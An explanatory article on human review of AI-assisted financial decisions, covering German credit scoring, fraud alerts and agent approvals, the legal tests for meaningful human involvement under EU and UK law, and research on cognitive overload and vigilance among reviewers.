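# Designing screens for human judgement in AI-assisted financial decisions, and the problem of cognitive overload

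## What does a person who reviews an AI's financial decision do?

In human review of AI-assisted financial decisions, software makes a recommendation, such as "reject this loan", and an employee, called the reviewer, checks it before the firm acts. The reviewer can accept the recommendation, change it or reject it. Banks, lenders and trading firms use this process for loan applications, suspicious payments and trades. They include a human reviewer partly because regulators expect one, and partly because a person can notice facts that never reached the software.

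Human review depends on the reviewer actually weighing the case. Approving recommendations without doing so is called rubber-stamping, and it is hard to detect because a careful approval ends in the same click. Reviewers may start rubber-stamping when the job demands too much of them. Every task places some demand on a person's limited working memory and attention, which psychologists call cognitive load. When the load exceeds what the person can handle, the result is cognitive overload, and decisions get worse. Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, examines how to prevent this. Consumer lending in Germany offers a detailed example of the reviewer's work.

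### A loan application in a German bank

Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, reconstructed the path of a German consumer loan from a roundtable with 13 experts and 13 interviews with 19 experts. Ten of the 19 interviewees worked for lenders, in roles from management to audit and IT. The others included debt counsellors, lawyers, and staff of Schufa, the main German credit-reference agency, and of BaFin, the financial supervisor. The study covers loans of up to about one million euros, a common industry risk threshold above which banks involve more people.

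The customer applies for a loan online or at a branch, where a front-desk adviser can help with the form. The bank's software then works out an internal rating from data the bank already holds, such as income, spending and account history. It combines this rating with an outside credit score, usually Schufa's, to produce a coloured light. The outside score reflects things like missed payments, the number of credit cards and current loans, and draws on data from third parties such as mobile phone companies. Green means that the bank should generally approve the loan, and red that it should refuse. Yellow means that the software has no clear answer, and the adviser passes the file to a risk analyst, who goes through the finances again, may consider other criteria, and decides largely independently of the software. Bankers call this second review the "four-eyes" principle.

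According to the people interviewed, the software applied fixed if-then rules that management had chosen and IT staff had programmed, and used no machine learning. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from HIIG, the Berlin institute where most of the team work, likewise concludes that adaptive AI was not yet in wide use for credit checks. Even so, some employees who worked closely with the traffic light called it AI, while managers took care to explain that it was not, and Züger and colleagues found that even some experts in the lending process overestimated what it could do. The confusion matters because an adviser who believes that a red light reflects what was learned from thousands of past loans has a reason to distrust her own doubts. If she knows that the light turned red because the income field was empty, she can ask whether the rule fits her customer. With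 a model that has learned its own patterns from data, there may be no such rule for her to look up, so the German case is in one respect an easy one.

Some customers did not fit the form. One adviser described a couple in which the man had accepted a severance offer shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months, and the severance money would comfortably cover the gap, but the software treated him as having no income, so its recommendation would always be negative unless somebody overruled it. Another banker recalled parents on parental leave who wanted a home loan. The banker had assumed this was out of the question until a colleague agreed that the case made sense and said to do everything by hand. A third interviewee blamed the online application forms, which have fixed fields and no free-text box where customers could explain their situation.

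In these cases the software applied its rules correctly to the data it had, but a person knew something more, usually from having talked to the customer. Züger and colleagues propose calling this part of the job the "special case handling role". A review screen that shows only the inputs the software has already used leaves the reviewer badly placed to add anything to them.

Discretion also hurts customers. An adviser might see nothing wrong with a business customer, but a colleague in the credit department could refuse the loan because the bank had once suffered a default in the same line of business. A financial researcher told Züger and colleagues about a lender that turned down loans with good figures if the employee had a bad gut feeling, though this was more common with property loans than with consumer credit. The study does not report how often staff departed from the light or how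 long they spent on a file. Because it relies on interviews, and people tend to describe their own judgement kindly, it is better evidence of which kinds of case need a person than of how well people handle them.

### Scores, thresholds and overrides

A score is a number that sums up a case, such as the estimated chance that a borrower will default or that a payment is fraudulent. A threshold is the cut-off at which the firm turns that number into an action. A traffic light needs two thresholds. Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100, where higher is safer, and sets its thresholds at 40 and 70. An applicant with 75 gets a green light, one with 30 gets a red light, and one with 55 gets a yellow light and goes to the analyst. If the lender raises the upper threshold to 80, the applicant with 75 also gets a yellow light and goes to the analyst, although her finances haven't changed.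 Thresholds therefore affect the reviewer's workload as well as the firm's risk. If the screen shows only the light, the reviewer also can't tell an applicant with 41 from one with 69, while applicants with 39 and 41 get different colours despite being almost identical.

An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the recommendation, as when an adviser gets a red-light loan approved by hand. In a yellow case, the software makes no recommendation and leaves the decision to an analyst, which is called deferral, so the analyst has nothing to override. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what it fails to flag, instead of checking for oneself. It is a more obvious danger for an adviser who sees a red or green light than for an analyst with a yellow case, though an analyst who can see the score may still rely on it. The bias can also be hard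 to notice, as when an adviser learns in conversation that a customer's employer is about to close but approves the loan because the light is green.

Sources differ on how much room advisers have to override the software. Züger and colleagues write that front-desk staff, and especially risk analysts, have a mandate from the bank to overrule it. According to HIIG's summary, front-desk staff have no authority to decide where the data are clear, and do so only in exceptional cases. Practice may vary between banks. Incentives probably matter as much as the formal rule. Züger and colleagues suggest that staff who fear serious consequences for a single wrong decision will be less willing to depart from the recommendation, and that a bonus tied to the volume of lending encourages more risk than one tied to accurate forecasts. If an adviser pushes through a red-light loan and the borrower defaults,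 the file also shows who approved it, whereas nobody finds out when an adviser follows a red light and turns away someone who would have repaid.

### Alerts, orders and agents

At a fraud or money-laundering desk, an analyst reviews the cases that software has flagged, which are called alerts. Her screen typically shows the payment, the parties to it, the account's recent history, and the rule or score that triggered the alert. She clears the alert or takes it further, by blocking the payment or sending the file to a colleague who decides whether to report it to the authorities. She has very little time to review a card payment in progress, because a customer is waiting. A pattern of transfers from last month can wait until tomorrow, but the number of other alerts waiting still puts her under pressure.

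Most of the alerts an analyst reviews may be false positives, meaning alerts on cases where nothing is wrong. For example, if 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, and the software catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments, it will raise 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so about one alert in twelve is real. These figures are invented, but the effect appears whenever what the software is looking for is rare. A false positive takes the analyst's time and may leave an honest customer unable to pay. Clearing a real fraud by mistake loses the money, and repeatedly missing money laundering can bring penalties on the bank.

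In *Bank CEOs' AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, Ruta Merkeviciute of the European Banking Authority, which writes rules for banks in the European Union, listed false positives in fraud detection among her worries. Her colleague Alain Otaegui said that banks' customer identity checks and fraud detection are already highly automated, and that banks should keep at least a minimum of human oversight. For credit assessments, Merkeviciute wanted people to check results at several points in a chain of AI processes, not only at the end. As the German loans show, a reviewer at the end of the chain sees a colour that already reflects any data-entry errors.

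A trader who confirms an order prepared by software sees less information and has less time than someone reviewing a loan. The order ticket shows what the firm is about to buy or sell, the quantity and the price, perhaps with a warning or two. Because prices move while she reads, she may have only seconds to decide. An order for the wrong quantity can execute almost at once, and the firm may then have to reverse it at a loss, whereas a bank that wrongly refuses a loan can reopen the file. The banks JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a *Financial Times* report.

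The newest kind of reviewer is the manager who approves the actions of an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with some independence. An agent might collect invoices, match them to orders, prepare the payments and stop for approval before sending them. The manager sees a request that describes the next action, often without the steps that led to it, and it tends to arrive while she is doing other work. She doesn't have to keep up with a moving market price, but the agent stays idle until she answers, which puts pressure on her to answer quickly. A careless approval may do no harm, or it may send money to the wrong account.

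How often agents go wrong is hard to determine. In EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders, 21% said their organisations let agents initiate financial transactions, and 99% reported at least one problem or near miss with an agent in the past year. The 99% figure is not very informative, because it includes wrong actions that somebody blocked in time and EY did not measure severity.

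Some firms may eventually stop asking a person to approve each decision. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes a spectrum in the Mills Review, a review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). People move along it from "operators", who use AI for defined tasks, to "observers", who monitor the results of systems that act continuously within set limits. An observer supervises a process and has no single case to accept or reject, so most of what follows about laying out a case on a screen would not apply to her.

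### How often a person still decides

The best current figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey of the industry with the FCA. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire, including the part about agents. Of those 105, 80% used agents to support human decisions, and only 2%, about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy to start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to within the next year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

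About 22% of the firms had agents that needed human approval for certain actions, as in the manager's case above. In 46%, agents could act within predefined rules, so a person may have written the limits without seeing the individual case. Together with the 80% and the 2% above, these shares add up to more than 100% because one firm can run several kinds of agent.

These are also shares of firms, so they don't show what proportion of financial decisions a person reviews. A firm that lets software settle a million small cases and sends a hundred large ones to people would count once in each column. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. The previous survey, from 2024, counted uses of AI instead of firms. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reported that 2% of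 those uses involved fully autonomous decisions and 55% involved some automated decision-making, with 24% of these leaving critical or ambiguous decisions to human oversight, much as the yellow light does. Because the two 2% figures measure different things, their agreement does not show that the level of autonomy has stayed the same.

"Human approval" can also mean approving the system before launch. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes that firms widely reported this kind of approval, but far fewer monitored and periodically reviewed their systems afterwards. 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for the AI systems they built, and 24% did so for systems from outside suppliers. At a firm without that understanding of a supplier's system, a reviewer may be checking output that none of her colleagues could explain to her. The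 survey still counts her as a person in the decision, but the legal tests of human review depend on whether she exercises any judgement.

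## When does human review count as real judgement?

A reviewer can open every file and have full authority over each loan, yet make no difference to who gets one. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of supervising an AI system to be reducing risk. They argue that a person does this effectively if and only if she meets four conditions.

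A reviewer needs causal power, meaning that she can change what the system does or what follows from it. She lacks it if the stop button is broken or if her colleagues ignore her objections by default. She needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of her situation, though not perfect knowledge, to recognise a risk and know what would avert it. She needs self-control, which here means that she can choose any of the courses of action open to her and carry it through. She may lack it if she hasn't slept, or if the work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. She also needs fitting intentions, meaning that she must want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to the other people the decision affects.

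### Two loan reviewers

Suppose a lender gives a reviewer full authority to approve or refuse loans, but only 50 seconds for each file. She keeps her causal power if an override takes one click, but not if it takes a written justification and a call to the customer, which she can't finish in that time. Sterz and colleagues accept that extreme time pressure can remove a person's power as well as her knowledge. The loss of knowledge is more obvious. When the German couple with the severance money applies, she can see that the software found no income but has no time to find out why.

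Her self-control is harder to judge. Sterz and colleagues count even a split-second reaction as self-controlled, so a short time limit doesn't rule out self-control by itself. But at 50 seconds a file, she would review 504 files in a seven-hour day, and exhaustion weakens self-control. Her intentions may be good throughout. Fifty seconds may also be enough for a complete form with a comfortable income, because she only needs enough knowledge to decide that case. Under the same limit, she can therefore review some files properly and rubber-stamp others.

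Suppose another lender gives its reviewer an hour for each file but cuts her bonus whenever she departs from the recommendation. Sterz and colleagues distinguish options that only seem to exist from options that are real but unattractive, and an override that costs her money is the second kind. She therefore keeps her causal power, unless her manager also reverses her overrides. An hour gives her ample access to the facts, although she has little reason to look for facts that she would lose money by acting on. Nothing prevents her from deciding to override and then doing it. But she is likely to fail the condition of fitting intentions, because she now wants to protect her pay as well as judge the loan. The paper describes a milder case, in which a reviewer who must file a report after every override lets a wrong recommendation stand because she doubts that she can explain herself well.

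This result is awkward because it blames the reviewer's motives, which her employer created. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, adopted the four conditions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) but replaced self-control with agency. It holds that operators can exercise agency only if they don't fear consequences from their organisation for overriding the system. On that reading, the bonus rule removes a condition that the firm has a duty to provide, so the remedy is to change the rule rather than give the reviewer more training.

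A real workplace can have both reviewers' problems at once. The EDPS describes Polish job centres where, between 2014 and 2019, advisers could override software that sorted job seekers into three categories of support. The advisers had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The case illustrates the four conditions but doesn't prove that they are the right ones. Sterz and colleagues have not tested their definition in an experiment, and they deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough in a given job.

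### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out that a firm may still fully automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on contract or consent must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the outcome.

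A lender whose staff review every refusal can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply. EU data protection authorities limited that argument in 2017, when they wrote that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". For the German lenders, the outcome depends on whether advisers can overrule a red light, which Züger and colleagues and HIIG's summary describe differently. A refusal may involve real review if advisers can overrule the light and consider doing so. If they can't, the software has in effect refused the customer, and the bank needs one of Article 22's exceptions.

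In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to credit-reference agencies, holding in case C-634/21 that a score from the agency Schufa can itself be an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The phrase leaves room for argument about how much weight is too much, but having an employee who always follows the score does not exempt it from Article 22. In February 2025 the court also ruled that firms must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to the person.

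Article 22 implies some features of the screen, though it doesn't prescribe a design. A reviewer who sees only a coloured light can hardly show that she did more than follow the score, so she needs the facts behind it and a way to reach a different result. If customers have a right to express their point of view, the software also needs a place to record it, which the German online forms lacked. The reviewer should see the customer's statement when she reopens the case.

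The known penalties concern cases that are easier to judge than a token review. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million in 2026 because software had deactivated drivers' accounts with no human review, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Uber has appealed. Lenders would get much better guidance from a case about an employee who clicked "approve" 500 times a day.

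Article 22 also covers only decisions about people. A decision to freeze someone's bank account may fall under it, but a trader's order or a manager's approval of a supplier's invoice generally won't, however little judgement goes into either.

### The British version

The UK still tests whether human involvement in a decision is meaningful, but it has changed the legal consequences. Since 5 February 2026, under Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Firms may now make significant decisions this way if they provide safeguards, with tighter restrictions where they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system. It may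 make firms more honest, because a British lender that doesn't want to pay for real review can say openly that software decides and offer the customer the safeguards.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, gives the most detailed account of what a lender must show if it claims human involvement. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO's draft guidance published on 31 March, says the reviewer should assess the decision while she can still affect it, and should have both the ability to influence the outcome and the authority to change it. She should be trained to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision.

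The ICO expects her to do this every time. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system beforehand doesn't count, so the firms in the Bank of England's survey that approve a system before launch have not reviewed its decisions by doing so. Typing in the customer's data doesn't count either. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software sets credit limits in real time and a person looks at a case only if the customer complains. The ICO treats those decisions as lacking meaningful human involvement.

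These criteria are easier to turn into design requirements than the European ones. The system has to hold the decision until the reviewer has finished, and give her a control that changes the outcome. The screen has to show the relevant data next to the recommendation and describe where the system tends to go wrong. The ICO also asks firms to keep a record of how the person took part. A note of what she considered would be much better evidence of her involvement than a timestamp and a user name, which would record only that she was present, but it would add work to every file.

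The draft is weaker on the two imaginary reviewers. The reviewer with 50 seconds can meet the criteria on authority and training, but she may not have time to take the relevant data into account. The ICO sets no minimum time, so the firm and the regulator would have to argue about whether 50 seconds is enough for that kind of file. The reviewer who loses her bonus has authority on paper, but the draft doesn't settle whether a financial penalty takes away her discretion.

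The text could still change. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, a statutory code that courts will have to take into account is unlikely to take effect until 2027. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that firms apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

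### Rules for the system and the firm

Under data protection law, the test is whether a person took part in a decision, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to build "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26(2) requires the firm using the system to ensure that these people have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

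Article 14 affects interface design more directly than the other legal texts here. It calls for an override and a stop control, output the reviewer can interpret, and information about the system's limits. The provision on automation bias is harder to turn into a feature. A line at the top of the screen reminding the reviewer not to over-rely on the software might satisfy a literal reading, but knowing about a bias doesn't give her the time or the facts to resist it. Sterz and colleagues think the provision looks out of place in the list because automation bias is only one of many psychological effects that matter, along with exhaustion and poor motivation.

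They also point out that Article 14(4) covers the system's output but doesn't mention its input. This is a serious gap for a loan reviewer. In the severance case, a reviewer who understood the output perfectly would still have refused the couple, because she also needed to know that the income field could not record the fact that mattered.

The Act lists the assessment of individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. An amending law postponed the duties for listed uses of this kind to 2 December 2027, so lenders have some time to prepare. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that the amending law took effect in July 2026.

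The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Firms must meet the first expectations from 7 October 2027 and the rest a year later. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) lists human oversight, testing, data governance and monitoring among the controls that firms should apply in proportion to their risks. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) adds that firms should scrutinise credit decisions more strictly and pay more attention to biased outcomes in them.

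According to press reports, these expectations apply to the institution and its board, and leave each firm to work out what a reviewer should see. They therefore give a screen designer less guidance than the British draft does. They also let a bank ask whether reviewing each case is the best use of its staff, whereas the ICO's criteria push a firm that wants to avoid the automated-decision rules towards having a person review every file.

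### Whether people can do what the rules assume

Rules like these may wrongly assume that a person can catch a system's errors. Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, examined 41 policy documents from around the world for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He found that the policies make this assumption and that the evidence doesn't support it. People rely too heavily on software and miss its mistakes, and they also override it when it is right. Training and confidence scores, which are meant to help, have had inconsistent effects.

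If that is correct, requiring a reviewer can do harm. A faulty system looks safer when a person reviews its decisions, so a firm may deploy software that it would otherwise have had to fix, and the customer may believe that somebody considered her case. The reviewer is also the easiest person to blame when something goes wrong. Green would require an organisation to have evidence that people can oversee a particular system before relying on them to do so.

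Part of this argument's force comes from a paradox Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Organisations install automatic systems because they do the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that they are working. In lending, this applies strongly to checking scores, because a reviewer can't tell by looking whether a 4% estimate of default should have been 6%. She can, however, add facts the software never had, such as a pension that starts in ten months. Green's objection is therefore stronger against a rule that expects reviewers to verify scores than against one that expects them to add missing facts. Neither Article 14 nor the ICO's criteria distinguish between these tasks.

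His evidence came from work on government algorithms, and it may apply less to banks, which lose money when their reviewers approve bad loans. But when reviewers wrongly refuse a good borrower, the bank records no loss that it could learn from.

The EDPS describes an experiment closer to banking, in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied hiring and lending decisions by 1,400 professionals. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. The obstacle was the reviewers' goals, which a clearer screen would be unlikely to change.

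The EDPS accepts much of Green's case. It warns against treating a person as a safety net for a defective system, and also wants institutional review before deployment. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, it suggests that the firm should presume the decisions are fully automated. But it still thinks oversight can work if organisations supply the right conditions, including enough time for each review, protection for staff who override the system, and training that exposes them to its failures. The interface should give reviewers control early enough to react, avoid excessive information, and use plain language without oversimplifying. The EDPS also warns that display colours can nudge reviewers towards hasty acceptance, which could be a problem for banks that use traffic-light indicators.

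Most of the EDPS's cases are failures. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, for instance, staff who were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices passed many of them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. Such cases are good evidence that oversight breaks down when these conditions are missing, but much weaker evidence for the claim Green wants organisations to prove, that reviewers will catch errors if a firm meets all the conditions.

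Ruta Merkeviciute calls for human checks at several points, not only at the end, which suggests another answer. An employee who compares a customer's payslip with the income field has a narrower question than the final reviewer, and a better chance of answering it in the time she has. Extra checks help less if each person trusts the one before. Suppose 100 applications contain a data-entry error and each of two checkers would catch half of the errors she looks for. About 25 errors get through if they work independently, but about 50 do if the second checker approves whatever the first has passed, even though both have signed the file.

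## What is cognitive overload, and what does it do to a reviewer?

A second checker who approves whatever the first one passed may be careless, or she may have no attention left to give the file. In a 1999 study of interruptions, Speier, Valacich and Vessey define information overload as input to a system that exceeds its capacity to process it. A reviewer's capacity depends largely on her working memory, the small store of facts she can keep in mind while reasoning with them. A crowded file or a long queue of simple files can exhaust it. A reviewer with almost nothing to do can also miss errors, which looks the same to her manager but needs a different remedy.

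### How much a person can hold in mind

George Miller made the limit on short-term memory famous in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). People can repeat back about seven digits, letters or words they have just heard. Miller argued that the limit applies to chunks, units that already mean something to the person, so a German banker remembers "BaFin" as one item while someone who doesn't know the name may have to remember five letters. In *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan looked at experiments in which people could not rehearse or group the items, and put the limit at about four chunks.

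A single loan can use up the roughly four chunks a reviewer can hold in working memory. Suppose an applicant earns €3,000 a month, already repays €900, and would repay another €350 on the new loan, and the bank caps all repayments at 40% of income. The reviewer needs all four numbers to see that repayments would reach about 42% of income, and she may also be trying to remember why she doubted the income figure. An experienced analyst who sees "42%" on the screen has only one chunk to remember. The four-chunk limit applies to what she must remember, so it doesn't mean that a screen should show at most four facts, or seven.

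The educational psychologist John Sweller developed cognitive load theory from *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988), in which he argued that students who solved problems by working backwards from the goal spent so much mental capacity on the search that they had little left for learning. Later versions distinguish intrinsic load, which comes from the number of things a person must consider together, from extraneous load, which comes from how they are presented. A self-employed applicant with three irregular incomes creates intrinsic load for any reviewer, though less for an experienced one. Having to memorise a figure from one tab to compare it with a figure on another adds extraneous load, which a better layout could remove without changing the decision.

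The distinction is useful to a designer, but Sweller's evidence came from students who were learning, and a loan reviewer is mostly applying what she knows. In a 2010 critique of the theory, Ton de Jong also objected that researchers can't easily measure the kinds of load separately. If they infer extraneous load from poor results, the theory can explain almost any result after the fact.

The best-known questionnaire for measuring total load is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also compare the scales in pairs to show which mattered more, and the researcher uses those comparisons to weight the average. Reviewing loans involves little physical demand on any screen, so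 an unweighted average would understate the difference between a good screen and a bad one.

Response time is easier to collect because the software usually logs it, but forty seconds on a file can mean either that the case was simple or that the reviewer didn't read it. A researcher can also give people a second task, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds. If they react more slowly while using one version of the screen, that version leaves them less spare capacity. This method can reveal differences that people don't notice, but it suits a pilot test better than a working lending desk because the tones are distracting.

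### When more information stops helping

In *Variation in Accounting Information Load* (1980), Cornelius Casey studied how much information bankers can use by asking loan officers to predict whether companies would go bankrupt. He started with financial ratios, such as debt relative to assets. *Information overload research in accounting* (Hartmann and Weißenberger, 2023), a review of 57 articles, reports that the officers' predictions became more accurate when Casey added balance sheets and income statements. Adding the notes to the accounts, the long explanatory text that follows the figures, brought no further improvement. This suggests that the extra reading wasted time the bank pays for, but it doesn't show that too much information made the officers' predictions worse.

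Chewning and Harrell (1990), in *The effect of information load on decision makers' cue utilization levels*, measured how much of the available information people used. Participants judged the financial distress of invented companies from up to eight cues, or single pieces of information, such as whether a company was in the top third of its industry on some measure. For each participant, the researchers fitted a statistical model that estimated the weight of each cue in the judgements, and counted the cues whose weight was clearly above zero. Some participants used more cues each time they received more, but others used fewer when they had eight than when they had six, and didn't realise it.

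With eight cues, the overloaded participants also judged less consistently and agreed less with one another. The companies were invented, so Chewning and Harrell could not check the judgements against real bankruptcies and used consistency and agreement as proxies for quality. In an earlier experiment, people who agreed more also tended to be more accurate, but a group can agree on a wrong answer.

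There are two other reasons for caution. Chewning and Harrell classed people as overloaded by how many cues they used, so some may have been classed that way by chance. And when a person judges erratically, fewer cues show a clear weight, which makes it hard to tell whether she ignored a cue or used it differently from one company to the next.

Researchers often describe the relation between information and decision quality as an inverted U, in which quality rises to a peak and then falls as information increases. The curve goes back to an experiment by Streufert and Schroder (1965), in which groups playing a tactical game about invading an island received varying amounts of information. The researchers counted how many of the players' decisions built on one another. That number rose and then fell, but it does not measure how good the decisions were.

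Later evidence on the curve is mixed. Of the accuracy studies that Hartmann and Weißenberger list, three found an inverted U, while others found only a decline or no effect. In one of the three, Hirsch and Volnhals (2012), participants could not reach the best answer until the researchers gave them additional cues, so the design guaranteed some improvement at first. Hartmann and Weißenberger conclude that accuracy is likely to fall once information passes a threshold, but they rate the link as "rather negative", a weaker grade than their "clear negative". These studies don't show that six or eight is the right number of facts for a loan screen, because the threshold depends on the task and on the facts.

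Impink and colleagues (2021) studied financial analysts doing their normal work, which makes theirs the most realistic of the three studies. They examined how analysts' forecasts changed as regulation made companies disclose more in their filings. The forecasts became more accurate up to a point, beyond which they became less accurate, arrived later and differed more from one another. The evidence is observational, so something else about the companies with long filings may have contributed, but it is a useful check on experiments with invented firms.

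The kind of information also matters. The accounting researcher Errol Iselin argued that relevant facts help a decision-maker by reducing uncertainty, until the effort of combining them outweighs the benefit, while even one irrelevant fact does harm because she has to filter it out. He also distinguished new measures from repeated ones, such as sales for another year. Hwang, Lin and Lin (1999), in *Information dimension, information overload and decision quality*, combined 31 experiments from 18 studies of bankruptcy prediction and found that adding new measures and repeating existing ones both lowered decision quality.

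*Properties of Accounting and Finance Information* (Gadenne and Iselin, 2000) found a more mixed effect when it compared bankers with statistical models at predicting which companies would fail. Additional cues helped the bankers by reducing their uncertainty, but irrelevant cues distracted them and not the models, so the bankers predicted less well than the models. For the German couple, a sixth year of account history would only have added reading, while one line about the severance payment would have changed the decision.

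As the amount of information grows, people examine a smaller share of it and may switch to simpler rules. *The Effects of Task Size and Similarity on the Decision Behavior of Bank Loan Officers* builds on research, mostly on consumers deciding what to buy, which found that people facing more options or more facts about each one tend to quickly eliminate any option that fails on a single criterion. A reviewer who did the same would refuse an applicant over one missed payment without looking at the savings that might make up for it. When the screen also shows a recommendation, the simplest rule is to follow it.

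Overloaded people are poor judges of their own state. Most of the studies Hartmann and Weißenberger reviewed found that additional information did not affect people's confidence in their decisions. In Hirsch and Volnhals's experiment, participants felt more overloaded as the number of cues rose from few to the best number, but not significantly more when it rose further. Reviewers may therefore say a crowded screen is fine when their bank asks, and NASA-TLX has the same weakness because it relies on self-reports. Asking reviewers what else they would like to see is also risky, since decision-makers tend to request more information than they can use well.

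### Too many cases

Schick, Gordon and Haka, in *Information Overload: A Temporal Approach* (1990), define a person as overloaded when the work demands more processing time than she has. On that definition, even short, clear files can overload a reviewer if enough of them arrive.

A column by a KPMG partner in Business Today in October 2026 warned that a team that used to review 50 decisions a day may soon face 500, and that at such volumes review can turn into approval without anyone deciding that it should. The figures are an illustration. If one person reviewed them all in a seven-hour day, she would have 8.4 minutes for each of 50 cases, but only about 50 seconds for each of 500. She could find out why an income field is empty in 8.4 minutes, but not in 50 seconds.

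Better design helps her only up to a point. If it cut the time needed to read and decide a case from two minutes to one, 500 cases would still take 500 minutes, 80 more than she has. The firm would need to hire another reviewer, send fewer cases to people, or accept that she will skip some of the reading. Otherwise, she has to choose which files to skim, and the obvious way to choose is by the recommendation.

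There is less evidence on the number of cases a reviewer handles than on the amount of information in each. Hartmann and Weißenberger find that more time tends to improve accuracy and agreement, but few studies have tested this. Impink and colleagues found that analysts who followed more companies took longer to produce their forecasts. Hirsch and Volnhals found that people became less confident when given less time, but not when given more cues, so reviewers may recognise time pressure more easily than a crowded screen.

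AI can increase the number of cases a reviewer faces because it prepares work faster than people can check it. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* (2026) cites an eight-month study of a US technology company where generative AI raised productivity but also brought "cognitive fatigue, burnout, and weakened decision-making". The study covers only one company, outside banking, but it fits the case of a manager who used to check ten invoices prepared by a colleague and now approves a hundred prepared by an AI agent.

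### Too little to do

The opposite problem became important during the Second World War, when radar operators had to watch a screen for hours for faint echoes. Norman Mackworth reproduced the task in the laboratory for *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, one each second, and pressed a key when it made a rare, irregularly timed jump of twice the usual distance. They missed roughly one jump in six during the first half-hour and about one in four during the second, and their performance changed little for the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this fall in detection over time the vigilance decrement.

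A loan reviewer's job differs from Mackworth's task in two ways that should help her. The double jump lasted a moment, while a wrong income figure stays on the screen until she closes the file, and she has to make a decision about every case. Mackworth's task is closer to the work of people who watch a stream of transactions for something odd, including the "observers" in Britain's Mills Review, who supervise systems that act on their own. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) reviewed studies in which people rated such tasks as hard and stressful, using NASA-TLX among other measures, so an observer may finish her shift exhausted even if she has had few events to deal with.

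Drawing on Mackworth's work, Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She also doubted the traditional remedy of making operators keep a log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A bank that hopes to prove human involvement by having reviewers fill in a comment box for every file should worry about the same problem.

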